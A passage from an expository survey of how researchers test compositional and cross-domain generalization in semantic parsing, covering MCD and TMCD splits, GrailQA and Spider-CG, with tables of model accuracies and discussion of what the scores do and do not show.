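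A greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without planning ahead, then builds the split. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, choosing whichever keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. Sometimes it also removes an example, so that an early choice doesn't block a better split. With the target for compounds set as high as possible, the result is a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split. Keysers and colleagues compared three of these with other splits of CFQ:

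| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Average length of training queries relative to test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.01 |
| Template | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| Length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.49 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.73–0.84 |

The template split hardly changes the compounds, because in such a large and varied dataset a query with a new template is usually made of combinations that are common in training.

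Three types of network without pretraining got over 97% right on the random split but averaged only 15–19% on the MCD splits. Across many splits, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11–22% for differences in length. The comparison may favor divergence, since Keysers and colleagues built most of the splits to vary it. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up, reports the same relationship for networks designed to handle composition and for the pretrained T5.

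Kim and Linzen object that an MCD split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. When a model fails, researchers can't identify the one thing it had not seen, as they can with "hedgehog". An MCD split also allows a compound to occur in both the training and test sets, while the combinations that COGS tests never appear in training. Hand-picked gaps are useful for diagnosing a failure, while a high divergence shows that the test is broadly different from training.

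### Human-written questions

An MCD split needs data generated by known rules, and questions written by people don't come with such rules. Shaw and colleagues therefore count atoms and compounds only in the queries, whose structure is known. They call the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split because the queries are the target, the output that the model has to produce. GeoQuery's queries are written as nested functions, so `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound.

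The algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples between the training and test sets until every atom occurs in training at least once. It then makes further swaps that increase compound divergence without removing any atom from training, and stops when it can't find another.

Suppose a dataset has eight questions, two for each of the queries `count(city)`, `count(state)`, `largest(city)` and `largest(state)`. A random split puts one question for each query in training and one in the test, so the compound divergence is 0. The algorithm can exchange the training question for `count(state)` with the test question for `count(city)`, which raises the divergence to 0.5. It can then exchange the training question for `largest(city)` with the test question for `largest(state)`, which raises it to 1. Training now contains only `count(city)` and `largest(state)`, and the test contains only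 `count(state)` and `largest(city)`.

Putting all the `count` queries in training and all the `largest` queries in the test would also give a divergence of 1. But then `largest` would be new vocabulary, so the condition on atoms rules out that split.

Shaw and colleagues compared TMCD with other splits of GeoQuery and Spider:

| Dataset and split | T5-Base accuracy | Compound divergence | Test questions with an unseen atom |
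|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, standard | 92.9% | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| GeoQuery, template | 87.0% | 0.07 | 0.9% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 54.3% | 0.19 | 0% |
| GeoQuery, length | 39.1% | 0.17 | 4.3% |
| Spider, random | 82.0% | 0.03 | 6.2% |
| Spider, TMCD | 60.9% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Spider, template | 59.2% | 0.08 | 30.3% |
| Spider, length | 49.0% | 0.08 | 27.4% |

The maximum divergence depends on the dataset. The algorithm reached only 0.18–0.19 on these datasets, compared with about 0.7 on CFQ. The figures are not strictly comparable because the definitions of a compound differ. The algorithm probably also had much less data to choose from, since GeoQuery has only a few hundred questions and Spider a few thousand.

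On GeoQuery, the TMCD split is far harder than the template split, which had looked nearly solved. On Spider, the two are about equally hard, although the template split has less than half the compound divergence. Its unseen atoms may partly explain why it is still as hard. Length splits are the hardest on both datasets, even though their compound divergence is no higher than that of the TMCD splits, so new compounds alone can't explain why T5 struggles with them.

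### What else changes between training and test

T5-Base made 201 errors on the GeoQuery TMCD split, and Shaw and colleagues used a trigram model to analyze where each one began. The trigram model predicts each symbol from the two before it by counting three-symbol sequences in the training queries. In 26% of the errors, T5 first went wrong where this model gave the correct symbol zero probability. For "how many states are next to major rivers", the correct query has `river` after `major` and a comma, a sequence that never occurred in training. T5 instead wrote `intersection`, which had followed `major` and a comma 28 times in the training queries. T5 followed a familiar pattern instead of the question's meaning, which is the kind of failure a compositional test is meant to reveal.

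Rare vocabulary may also have contributed. In 53% of all 201 errors, a group that can overlap with the 26%, the correct query contained an atom that occurred in only one training example. Such an atom satisfies the condition for a TMCD split, but T5 had very little chance to learn it. Without the matching figure for correct answers, we can't tell how much harder these rare atoms made the questions, but another result from the same experiments suggests that they matter. On Spider, T5 normally received the database's schema with each question. When Shaw and colleagues left the schema out, T5-Base lost 5.5 points on the random split but 18.6 points on the TMCD split, although every atom in the TMCD test had occurred in training. A list of the table and column names may make up for having seen a name too rarely in training.

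Length also affects scores on splits that don't select for it. In the MCD splits of CFQ, the training queries are on average 16–27% shorter than the test queries. A longer query usually has more clauses, and exact match requires every clause to be right. A parser that gets each clause right 95% of the time, independently, will get about 86% of three-clause queries and 60% of ten-clause queries right, even if none of them contains a new combination. On one of the MCD splits, the most common error was leaving out a clause.

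In COGS, the deeper sentences are also longer, so Kim and Linzen checked whether length could explain the errors by looking at ordinary test sentences with long logical forms. Recurrent networks got 68% of these right, but only 2% of the sentences with deeper chains of phrases like "in the bottle on the table", so depth itself seems to be a problem for them. The transformer got only 13% of the long ordinary sentences right, so much of its failure on deep sentences could be due to length.

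Notation can also affect scores, although the test is meant to measure whether a model can work out meanings. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of COGS's logical forms that strongly affect results. For instance, COGS numbers each variable by the position of a word in the sentence, so a longer sentence can require numbers that a model has never had to write. Kim and Linzen found that wrong numbers were the only mistake in 0.5% of the errors on deep sentences, while 90.3% involved stopping too early. The numbering is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these failures, but this doesn't rule out the other details.

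### Scores since 2022

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, achieved much higher scores without retraining a model. They prompted a large language model to analyze a sentence's grammar, translate its simpler parts and then build up to the full query. This method scored 95% on the MCD splits of CFQ and 99.2% on COGS. They also cite a score of 99.7% on SCAN for an earlier version that used only 14 worked translations in the prompt. However, people designed the steps for breaking a sentence down, and the COGS score is for simplified logical forms without variables, which avoids the numbering problem.

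The most recent scores for ordinary fine-tuning come from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, in which Fu and Liu tested two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model to reproduce the correct answers. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates eight answers to each question and training favors those with higher rewards. In the table, the arrow shows the change from fine-tuning to the better of two reward schemes:

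| Test | Networks without pretraining, 2017–2020 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 69.0% → 71.5% | 78.1% → 79.1% |
| SCAN, length | 20.8% | 11.9% → 23.4% | 18.4% → 22.7% |
| COGS | 16–35% | 81.1% → 83.9% | 82.1% → 83.2% |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 15–19% | 81.1% → 83.9% | 78.7% → 80.8% |
| GeoQuery, template | – | 50.4% → 52.5% | 73.7% → 77.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | – | 43.2% → 46.2% | 28.2% → 33.8% |

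The improvement on CFQ is very large, but on SCAN's length split these models do about as well as the best small recurrent network of 2017, and on "turn left" they do worse. Scores on COGS have also risen a lot, but they are still below the 86% that a model could reach without getting any new structure right. GeoQuery scores depend heavily on how researchers split the data. T5-Base, a much smaller model than Llama, got 87.0% on Shaw and colleagues' template split, while Llama got about 50% on a different split.

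Fu and Liu also found signs of the copying that Shaw and colleagues had seen in T5. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers contained more of the three-symbol sequences common in training than wrong answers after reinforcement learning did. On SCAN's length split, a fine-tuned Llama model got 11.0% of commands right with one attempt, and 23.8% right at least once in ten attempts. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 23.9% and 24.4%. So the extra training mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, and hardly increased the number of commands it could solve.

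These models are much smaller than the strongest ones of 2026, so their scores can't show how well the best systems perform. *COGITAO* (2025) tests two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but its tasks involve transforming grids of colored shapes, not language. Both did reasonably well on familiar transformations and on grids with new sizes or objects, but much worse on new combinations of transformations. They did better when the tasks had descriptive names like "rotate90" instead of codes like "t1", so knowledge from outside the test also affected the results.

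A high score on an artificial test can also come from a method that works only on that test. Shaw and colleagues built a program that searches for the smallest set of grammar rules that explains the training data. It reduced 16,727 SCAN examples to 21 rules and scored 100% on every SCAN test they tried, including length and MCD, but only 0.5% on Spider's TMCD split. This fits the view in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) similarly cautions that the many specialized methods with near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS need extra training data or major changes to the network that nobody has shown to work at larger scale.

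In 2026, researchers still use SCAN and COGS, often for controlled experiments on small networks. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), for example, trains transformers from scratch on between 4% and 80% of SCAN's training commands to predict which combinations they will get wrong. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) checks its copy of an earlier system on the test with a withheld verb. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) adds tests of new sentence structures to SCAN, because it originally had none.

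## How is a test of new domains built, and what did the first ones show?

To test new domains, designers withhold whole databases or subject areas from training, along with all the names in them, whereas in compositional tests they make sure that every atom occurs in training. No parser could guess the table and column names in an airline's database, so a new-domain test also gives the model a description of the database with each question.

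### Withholding whole databases

To build such a test around the small parser, a designer would collect questions about many databases, perhaps for a university, a library, a hospital and an airline. Each database, with all its questions, goes either to training or to the test. If the airline goes to the test, the model's input for the Denver question might be:

`airline: Which flights leave from Denver? | flight: number, origin, weekday`

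The training set needs many databases. With only one, the database description is the same in every example, so a model that ignores it can still get every training question right. Using the description helps much more when there are a hundred databases.

Yu and colleagues' Spider dataset has 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries from 138 subject areas. Shaw and colleagues gave T5 the database's name, the question, and then the names of all the tables and their columns, much as in the example above. They limited the input to 512 tokens, which cut the list of names short in about 5% of the training examples.

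Researchers can also take an existing dataset and pick out the test questions that use new schema items. *FC-KBQA* (2023) does this for ComplexWebQuestions, a set of questions about Freebase, and finds 576 among 3,519 test questions. Gu and colleagues thought most such datasets probably contain some of these questions, but too few for a systematic test. Many of the questions probably also come from familiar subject areas, like a question about a new `room` column in the `course` table. Withholding a whole domain also removes the related names from training, so the model can't rely on them.

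### The same models on shared and unseen databases

Shaw and colleagues tested T5 on both kinds of split. Their random, length and TMCD splits, which use the same databases for training and test, belong to Spider-SSP, while Spider-XSP is the standard setting with unseen databases. The scores are percentages by exact match:

| Test | T5-Base without schema text | T5-Base | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
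| SSP, random | 76.5 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| SSP, TMCD | 42.3 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| SSP, length | 42.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| XSP, unseen databases | – | 57.1 | 70.0 |

Unseen databases were slightly harder than new combinations for T5-Base and about equally hard for T5-3B. Each test had about a thousand questions, so even the 3.8-point gap for T5-Base could be due to chance. Model size had a clearer effect, with T5-3B (3 billion parameters) scoring higher than T5-Base (220 million) by 3.6 points on the random split, 8.7 on TMCD and 12.9 on unseen databases.

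Shaw and colleagues were surprised by how well T5-3B did on XSP. It nearly matched RYANSQL, a system designed for this task, which had the best score (70.6%) among systems given only the names of tables and columns. Their own grammar-learning program, which had solved every SCAN test they tried, got 0% on XSP. That score is little evidence about how the program handles unseen databases, because it also got only 1.3% on the random SSP split. It needed 4,155 rules to cover 3,282 training examples, so it had found hardly any general rules for SQL.

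The SSP and XSP scores are not strictly comparable, for three reasons. First, the questions differ, because SSP uses the 51 databases in Spider's original training set that have more than 50 examples each, while XSP tests on other databases. The 82.0% score on the random split shows how hard the SSP questions are for a model trained on the same databases, but no such score exists for the XSP questions.

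Second, the XSP models trained on more SQL examples overall. Each SSP model trained on about 3,280 examples, while the XSP models trained on Spider's standard training set, which contains all 4,376 questions used in SSP and others. Third, XSP doesn't control the combinations in its queries, so some of its test questions may need structures that are rare or absent in training.

So the drop from 82.0% to 57.1% doesn't measure how much a new schema lowers performance. Researchers could measure that more cleanly by testing two models on the same questions after training only one of them on other questions about the same databases.

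### What the description of the schema does

Leaving out the schema description hurt T5-Base most on the TMCD split, but the model also lost 6.5 points on the length split and about 14 on a template split. All these tests use databases that the model had trained on, and the input still included the database's name, so the model could in principle have remembered each database's columns.

Rare names may explain part of the loss on the TMCD split. Another plausible reason is that, without the description, the model can learn about a column only from how training queries use it. In the small parser's training set, `credits` appears only as a condition, so no example shows that a query can also return it. A description that lists `credits` next to `title` and `teacher` shows that it is a column like the others.

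The schema text therefore helps with new combinations as well as new domains. A comparison of the two should include it in both tests. Otherwise, a low compositional score may partly reflect the missing schema text.

### Three kinds of question in one dataset

Freebase is much too large for the input format that worked for Spider. The part that Gu and colleagues used has 2,038 classes and 6,265 relations in 86 domains. Their dataset, GrailQA, covers familiar questions, new combinations and new domains in a single test.

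They built it in several steps:

1. A program generated logical forms with up to four relations and at most one function, such as counting, a superlative ("largest") or a comparison ("at least"). Graduate students kept the 86.5% that a real user might plausibly ask about.
2. A student wrote a question for each logical form, and another student checked it.
3. Crowd workers rephrased the questions, and other workers judged the results. Gu and colleagues discarded 17.4% of the new versions.
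4. They then put other entities into the questions and replaced many formal names with common ones, such as "Obama" for Barack Obama.

This process turned 4,969 basic logical forms into 64,331 questions. One of them asks for theaters that hold at least 10,000 people and have staged something produced by Bob Boyett. Its logical form combines the relations `producer`, `staged_here` and `capacity` with the function for "at least". The question tests a new combination if other questions in training cover all of these parts, and a new domain if the whole theater domain is missing from training.

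The training set has 44,337 questions. The development set, which researchers use to adjust their systems, has 6,763, and the test set, whose answers are not public, has 13,231. In both the development and test sets, a quarter of the questions are i.i.d., a quarter use familiar schema items in a new logical form, and half come from domains absent from training. The development set has five such domains and the test set has ten.

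### Generating a query or choosing one

Gu and colleagues built two systems that use the same network in different ways. The generating model writes a logical form one symbol at a time, choosing each symbol from a list of entities, functions and schema items. A list of everything in Freebase would be enormous, so they kept only the schema items within two relations of an entity mentioned in the question. Without this pruning, the model did worse on all three kinds of question.

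The ranking model scores candidate logical forms and picks the best one, rather than writing its own. A program generates the candidates by starting from each entity in the question and listing every logical form with up to two relations, with or without a count. The correct logical form is on the list for about 80% of questions. The rest include questions with more than two relations and many with superlatives, such as "which chemical element was first discovered?", which mentions no entity to start from.

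Gu and colleagues also tried two ways of representing words, GloVe and BERT, both pretrained on general text. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT processes the question together with the names of schema items, so each word's representation depends on the other words.

They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit. F1 combines precision, the share of returned answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that were returned. If four flights leave from Denver and a query returns two of them and nothing else, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%. The F1 scores on the test set were:

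| System | Familiar questions | New combinations | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating, with BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Generating, with GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Ranking, with BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Ranking, with GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |

Replacing BERT with GloVe in the generating model makes almost no difference on familiar questions, the only kind a random split would test. But it cuts the score on new combinations by about half and the score on new domains almost to zero.

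Gu and colleagues give the example "What home games did the Oakland Raiders play?", which is about American football, a domain missing from training. With BERT, the generating model chose the right relation, `football_game.home_team`. With GloVe, it chose `sports_team.arena_stadium`, which it had seen in training. This kind of error was common with GloVe and much rarer with BERT.

However, BERT continued to adapt during training on GrailQA, while the GloVe vectors stayed fixed because adjusting them made results slightly worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Some of GloVe's weakness was also inconsistency, since the ranking model using it could often answer one version of a question but not another. In a separate analysis that supplied the correct entities, Gu and colleagues grouped related questions and gave credit for a whole group if a model got any question in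 it right. By this lenient measure, the ranking model did better with GloVe than with BERT on questions outside the training distribution.

Whether new domains or new combinations are harder depends on the model's design. New domains were harder for the generating model but slightly easier for the ranking model with BERT. QGG, an earlier ranking system that Gu and colleagues adapted, also did better on new domains (36.6) than on new combinations (33.0).

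There are two likely reasons. First, the ranking model's candidates come from facts about the entities in the question, so the list leaves out many familiar but wrong relations and often includes the right one, even if its name is new. Second, each candidate can contain at most two relations, which probably hurts the model more on new combinations, since those questions are likely to be more complex.

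Gu and colleagues also examined 100 questions that the ranking model got wrong. In 34 cases, the correct query was not among the candidates it ranked. In 33, the system failed to identify an entity, such as the game *Rock Band* from the abbreviation "RB". Only 26 errors came from choosing the wrong relation, the part of the task that a new schema most directly makes harder.

### Whether the order has held

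The official leaderboard, on DKI Lab's *GrailQA* website, lists test scores for 23 systems from January 2021 to September 2024. Of these, 22 scored 1 to 18 F1 points higher on new combinations than on new domains. The exception is Gu and colleagues' ranking model with BERT.

The two scores don't always rise together. ReTraCk, a system from 2021, beat that ranking model by 17 points on new combinations but scored 3 points lower on new domains. The leading system, SG-KBQA, is ahead of the next best by 2.8 points on new combinations and 2.3 on new domains. One of its main changes, described in *Beyond Seen Data* (2025), was to add schema information to the step that generates the query.

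More recent systems mostly report scores on the development set. *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (2025) attributes this to restrictions on the test server. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GAPD*, compare several of these systems, including their own and the one from *KBQA-R1* (2025). Both use Llama-3.1-8B and work in steps. The model might ask for the relations attached to an entity, see what the knowledge base returns, and then decide what to do next. The table combines these results with scores from the leaderboard, including those of two older systems, RnG-KBQA and TIARA, that have scores on both sets:

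| System | Test set: new combinations | Test set: new domains | Development set: new combinations | Development set: new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTraCk (2021) | 70.9 | 52.5 | – | – |
| RnG-KBQA (2021) | 71.2 | 69.2 | 68.9 | 74.7 |
| TIARA (2022) | 76.5 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| SG-KBQA (2024) | 85.1 | 80.8 | – | – |
| *KBQA-R1* (2025) | – | – | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | – | – | 87.0 | 88.7 |

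The new domains in the development set seem to be easier than those in the test set. TIARA scored 2.7 points higher on new combinations than on new domains in the test set, but 5.9 points lower in the development set. RnG-KBQA's order reversed in the same way. The main difference is in the questions, which may explain why the newest systems score higher on new domains than on new combinations, even if new domains have not become easier in general.

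A general weakness of domain tests is that even thousands of questions can be a small sample of domains. The roughly 3,400 new-domain questions in the development set come from only five domains. If two of those happen to have clear relation names, the average rises for every system.

Not every recent system does better on new domains than on new combinations in the development set. KBQA-o1 (2025) scored 76.1 on new domains and 77.6 on new combinations. The system in *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) scored much higher on new domains (84.1) than on new combinations (70.6), but its scores come from a random sample of 600 questions, of which only about 150 would be new combinations.

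### Whether the questions are equally hard

GrailQA's splitting rules don't ensure that its three groups of questions are equally complex. About 69% of its questions involve a single relation, and 83% involve no function. Scores fell quickly for all of Gu and colleagues' systems as the number of relations rose, so a difference in complexity between the groups would affect the comparison.

The rules are also likely to divide simple questions unevenly between the compositional and domain groups. If a question has one familiar relation and no function, there are few ways for its logical form to be new, so simple questions will seldom fall in the compositional group. But a question from a missing domain counts as new however simple it is.

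One way to check is to look at models that were never trained on GrailQA. For them, all three groups are equally new, so any differences should come from the questions themselves. Sun and colleagues prompted four general-purpose models to use the same step-by-step method without fine-tuning them. The last row of this table is their own system, which did train on GrailQA:

| Model | Familiar to a trained system | New combinations | New domains |
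|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, prompted | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| gpt-5.3-codex, prompted | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5, prompted | 70.1 | 65.7 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5, prompted | 62.1 | 64.4 | 75.5 |
| Sun and colleagues' trained system | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |

All four prompted models scored highest on the new domains, by 8 to 14 points. *PPoGA* (2026), which prompts the older GPT-3.5, also reports a higher score on new domains (82.3) than overall (78.9). So the questions from new domains in the development set are apparently easier in themselves.

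The test set may have the same imbalance, though the evidence is weaker. KB-BINDER, a 2023 system that prompted an OpenAI model with worked examples, scored 44.0 on new domains and 36.6 on new combinations. *Few-shot In-context Learning for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2023) describes these as test-set scores, but the system is not on the official leaderboard.

The prompted models also provide a rough baseline for the trained one. Sun and colleagues' system beats Claude 4.6 Sonnet by 25 points on familiar questions, 18 on new combinations and 7 on new domains. Its lead over each of the other three models shrinks in the same order. So training on GrailQA seems to help less with new domains than with new combinations, even though the trained system scores nearly the same on both.

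This comparison is only suggestive, because the trained system uses a different and much smaller model than the prompted ones, which may also have seen GrailQA's public questions during pretraining. A better baseline would be the same Llama model before training on GrailQA. Still, the raw scores of 87.0 and 88.7 do not show that the two kinds of generalization are equally hard.

### What else changes with the domain

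Questions in a held-out GrailQA domain use new names but are otherwise much like those in training. The same program generated their logical forms, and crowd workers rephrased the questions under the same instructions. Real users may ask other kinds of questions and phrase them differently.

Gu and colleagues tested this on WebQ, a set of real Google searches that Freebase can answer. They supplied the correct entities to keep the test simple. Their ranking model had an F1 of 43% after training only on GrailQA, compared with 67% after training on WebQ. Khosla, Dutt and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reasons for Non-generalizability of KBQA systems*, likewise found a significant drop in performance when they took models that generalize well on GrailQA and tested them on other datasets without further training.

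A new domain also brings new combinations. Some are unavoidable, because if `origin` never occurs in training, no compound that contains it can occur there either. If half the compounds in a test contain new names and the other half have the same relative frequencies as in training, the compound divergence is 1 − 0.5^0.9, or about 0.46. That is more than twice the divergence of Shaw and colleagues' TMCD splits.

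That figure exaggerates how much the model has to recombine. For the Denver question, the model only has to put new names into a familiar query.

Often, though, the structure changes too. The university database has a single table, so none of its queries combines two tables. If the airline keeps its flights in one table and its airports in another, "Which flights leave from airports in Colorado?" requires a join between them. The parser would then need an operation it has never used, as well as the new names.

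Questions can also mix familiar and new domains. The GrailQA question "Which tropical cyclone has affected Palau and part of Hong Kong?" involves three relations and draws on both the location and meteorology domains. If the training data covered location but not meteorology, the model would have to combine familiar relations with new ones without any training examples that combine the two domains.

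Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their zero-shot level includes such combinations of new items. A low score on new domains can therefore come from the names, the structures or both. To separate these causes, researchers need to vary the database and the structure of the questions independently, as in Spider-CG, a later benchmark that recombines parts of Spider's questions.

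## What happens when both shifts occur together?

Spider-CG lets researchers change the database, the structure of the questions or both, and compare the results. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Compositional Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Component Alignment*, built it by splitting Spider's questions into clauses and recombining them. Some of the new questions are about databases in Spider's training set, and the others are about databases not in that set.

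### Cutting and recombining questions

Gan and colleagues split each question where a new clause or modifier begins, using a program that finds the grammatical relations between words. A few extra rules fixed common mistakes, such as splitting a column name. Two graduate students then wrote the part of the query that each clause expresses. The result, Spider-SS (for "sub-sentence"), covers Spider's 7,000 training and 1,034 development questions. In a sample of 500 questions, fewer than 3% had unsatisfactory splits.

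SQL queries don't divide into clauses as neatly as English questions do. One Spider question asks for locations that have tracks with more than 90,000 seats and tracks with fewer than 70,000. The SQL for this needs two complete queries joined by `INTERSECT`, although the question mentions locations only once. Gan and colleagues therefore wrote the queries in NatSQL, a simplified notation that is closer to English and can be converted to SQL by a program. In NatSQL, the three clauses of the question become `SELECT Track.Location`, `WHERE Track.Seating > 90000` and `AND Track.Seating < 70000`.

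Spider-CG contains questions made by recombining the clauses that express conditions or a sort order, while leaving alone the part that names what to return. Suppose the university's users have asked "List the courses that meet on Friday" and "Who teaches the courses that carry four credits?" Replacing the first question's last clause with the second's gives "List the courses that carry four credits". Appending it instead gives "List the courses that meet on Friday and that carry four credits". Clauses move only between questions about the same database, because a condition on credits has no meaning in an airline's database.

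This table shows the four sets of questions with examples from the small parser's world. Rai and colleagues gave them the labels.

| | Clause substituted | Clause appended |
|---|---|---|
| Training database | **Neither shift** (20,686 questions): "List the courses that carry four credits" | **New composition** (18,793): "List the courses that meet on Friday and that carry four credits" |
| Unseen database | **New domain** (2,883): "List the flights that leave from Denver" | **Both** (3,237): "List the flights that leave on Friday and that leave from Denver" |

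Automatic checks required that both clauses of each new question described the same noun, that no condition appeared twice, and that the query had at most three conditions. Gan and colleagues judged about 99% of a sample of 2,000 questions acceptable, though some are odd, such as one that asks for the names of employees named Mark Young.

### One model's four scores

Rai and colleagues trained T5-Base on Spider's training questions, with NatSQL queries, and tested it on all four sets. The scores are averages over three runs:

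| Score | Neither shift | New domain | New composition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 83.8 | 69.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| Execution accuracy | 88.1 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 54.9 |

Exact-match accuracy falls 14.7 points with a new domain and 23.6 points with new composition, and Rai and colleagues conclude that new composition is harder. But execution accuracy falls by nearly the same amount in both cases, 17.0 points with a new domain and 17.8 with new composition.

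The disagreement comes from the appended questions. On these, T5-Base's execution accuracy is about 10 points higher than its exact match, compared with only 2 to 4 points on the substituted questions. Zhong and colleagues found that exact match is less reliable on complex queries. But a wrong query is also more likely to pass on execution when there are many conditions. If no course meets all three conditions in a question, for example, a query with one wrong condition will probably return nothing as well. Exact match is therefore likely to exaggerate how much new composition lowers accuracy, and execution accuracy may understate it.

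### Whether the losses add up

If each shift lowers the score by the same number of points whether or not the other is present, T5-Base's exact-match score should fall by 14.7 + 23.6 = 38.3 points when both occur, from 83.8 to 45.5. The actual score is 45.0. For execution accuracy, the predicted score is 88.1 − 17.0 − 17.8 = 53.3, and the actual score is 54.9.

Another reasonable way to predict the combined score is to multiply the effects of the two shifts. A new domain leaves T5-Base with 82% of its exact-match score and new composition leaves it with 72%, so the two together might leave 0.82 × 0.72, or about 59%, which would be a score of 49.6. Multiplying makes sense if the two shifts cause errors independently, because some questions would then fail for both reasons but count as wrong only once. T5-Base's actual exact-match score is lower than this prediction. For execution accuracy,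 multiplying predicts 56.7, and the actual score falls between that and the earlier prediction.

Gan and colleagues' results show that the close agreement with the sum is not a general rule. They tested RATSQL and GNN, two parsers whose networks were designed to link the words of a question to a schema. RATSQL came in three versions, with word representations from GloVe, BERT or GAP, the last of which also had pretraining for text-to-SQL. Some systems learned from whole questions and others from one clause at a time. The last column shows the score that each system would get if the two losses simply added up:

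| System | Trained on | Neither shift | New domain | New composition | Both | Both, if losses add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATSQL, GAP | Whole questions, SQL | 80.9 | 70.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 | 34.6 |
| RATSQL, GAP | Whole questions, NatSQL | 90.2 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 52.6 |
| RATSQL, GAP | Single clauses, NatSQL | 91.4 | 76.7 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| RATSQL, BERT | Whole questions, SQL | 79.5 | 72.0 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 37.6 |
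| RATSQL, BERT | Whole questions, NatSQL | 83.2 | 69.4 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 40.8 |
| RATSQL, BERT | Single clauses, NatSQL | 91.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| RATSQL, GloVe | Whole questions, NatSQL | 79.1 | 60.7 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 22.2 |
| RATSQL, GloVe | Single clauses, NatSQL | 88.8 | 63.3 | 72.1 | 44.1 | 46.6 |
| GNN, GloVe | Whole questions, NatSQL | 67.3 | 57.5 | 30.4 | 25.1 | 20.6 |
| GNN, GloVe | Single clauses, NatSQL | 71.9 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 34.6 | 32.0 |

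The sum is accurate to within 2.6 points for the systems trained on single clauses, but all six systems trained on whole questions score 4.5 to 12.3 points higher under both shifts than the sum predicts.

One likely reason is that a system already failing on half the appended questions has fewer correct answers left to lose when the database changes. But this overlap can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the losses still predicts scores 3 to 8 points too low for the five RATSQL systems trained on whole questions.

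The questions themselves probably account for some of the rest. When trained on ordinary SQL, RATSQL with BERT scored slightly higher with both shifts (47.2) than with new composition alone (45.1). An unfamiliar database seems unlikely to help, so the appended questions about unseen databases may be easier. By Spider's difficulty ratings, 30.4% of them are "extra hard", compared with 39.3% of the appended questions about training databases.

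No system did much worse with both shifts than the sum of its losses from each shift alone predicts. The largest shortfall is 2.5 points, for the GloVe version of RATSQL trained on single clauses. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that combining a new domain with new composition creates an extra difficulty. Scores with both shifts are low because each shift lowers them separately.

### Cleaner tokens and marked clauses

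Researchers can also test whether the two shifts involve different abilities by changing something about the model and seeing which scores improve. Rai and colleagues made two such changes to T5-Base. These are the gains in exact match, in points:

| Change | Neither shift | New domain | New composition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner tokenization | +2.1 | +5.0 | +5.0 | +9.2 |
| Marked clause boundaries | +2.5 | +0.2 | +9.6 | +8.5 |
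| Both changes | +2.8 | +7.5 | +10.9 | +16.0 |

They added spaces to names like `pet_age` and `farm.cows`, and spelled out abbreviations such as `avg`, so that the tokenizer would produce whole words. They found 243 badly split words and names in 50 questions about unseen databases. Their method fixed 140 of these but left others, such as "id", which T5's tokenizer splits into "i" and "d".

Readable column names help with new composition as well as new databases, raising exact match by 5.0 points under either shift alone. Execution accuracy improves more for a new domain (7.5 points) than for new composition (3.5). The benefit also seems to shrink as models grow. On Spider's original development questions, which use unseen databases, cleaner tokenization raised exact match by 7.2 points for T5-Base but by less than 1.5 for the much larger T5-3B.

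The other change put numbered markers around each clause in the question and around the matching part of the query. In "How many heads of the departments are older than 56?", for example, one pair of markers encloses "are older than 56" and an identical pair encloses the condition on age in the query. The markers raised exact match by 9.6 points for new composition but by only 0.2 for a new domain. Execution accuracy rose by 7.6 and 2.0 points, respectively, so the markers may help a little with new domains too.

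Rai and colleagues also compared 50 errors made with both the markers and cleaner tokenization to errors made with cleaner tokenization alone. With the markers, the model more often used columns that did not exist or misspelled the values in a condition. They suspect this happened because the markers cover only the question and not the schema description. If so, the markers draw the model's attention to the structure of the question and somewhat away from the schema, which would fit the markers' small effect on new domains.

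Knowing where the clauses are doesn't automatically help. Rai and colleagues also tried Yin and colleagues' method, which uses the same annotations to train the model's attention, the mechanism that controls which words it draws on at each step. When they added this method to cleaner tokenization, exact match rose by 2.1 points with both shifts but fell by 2 to 3 points on each of the other three sets. They write that this may be because the method pushes all the attention heads toward the same links between question and query, although different heads normally have different functions.

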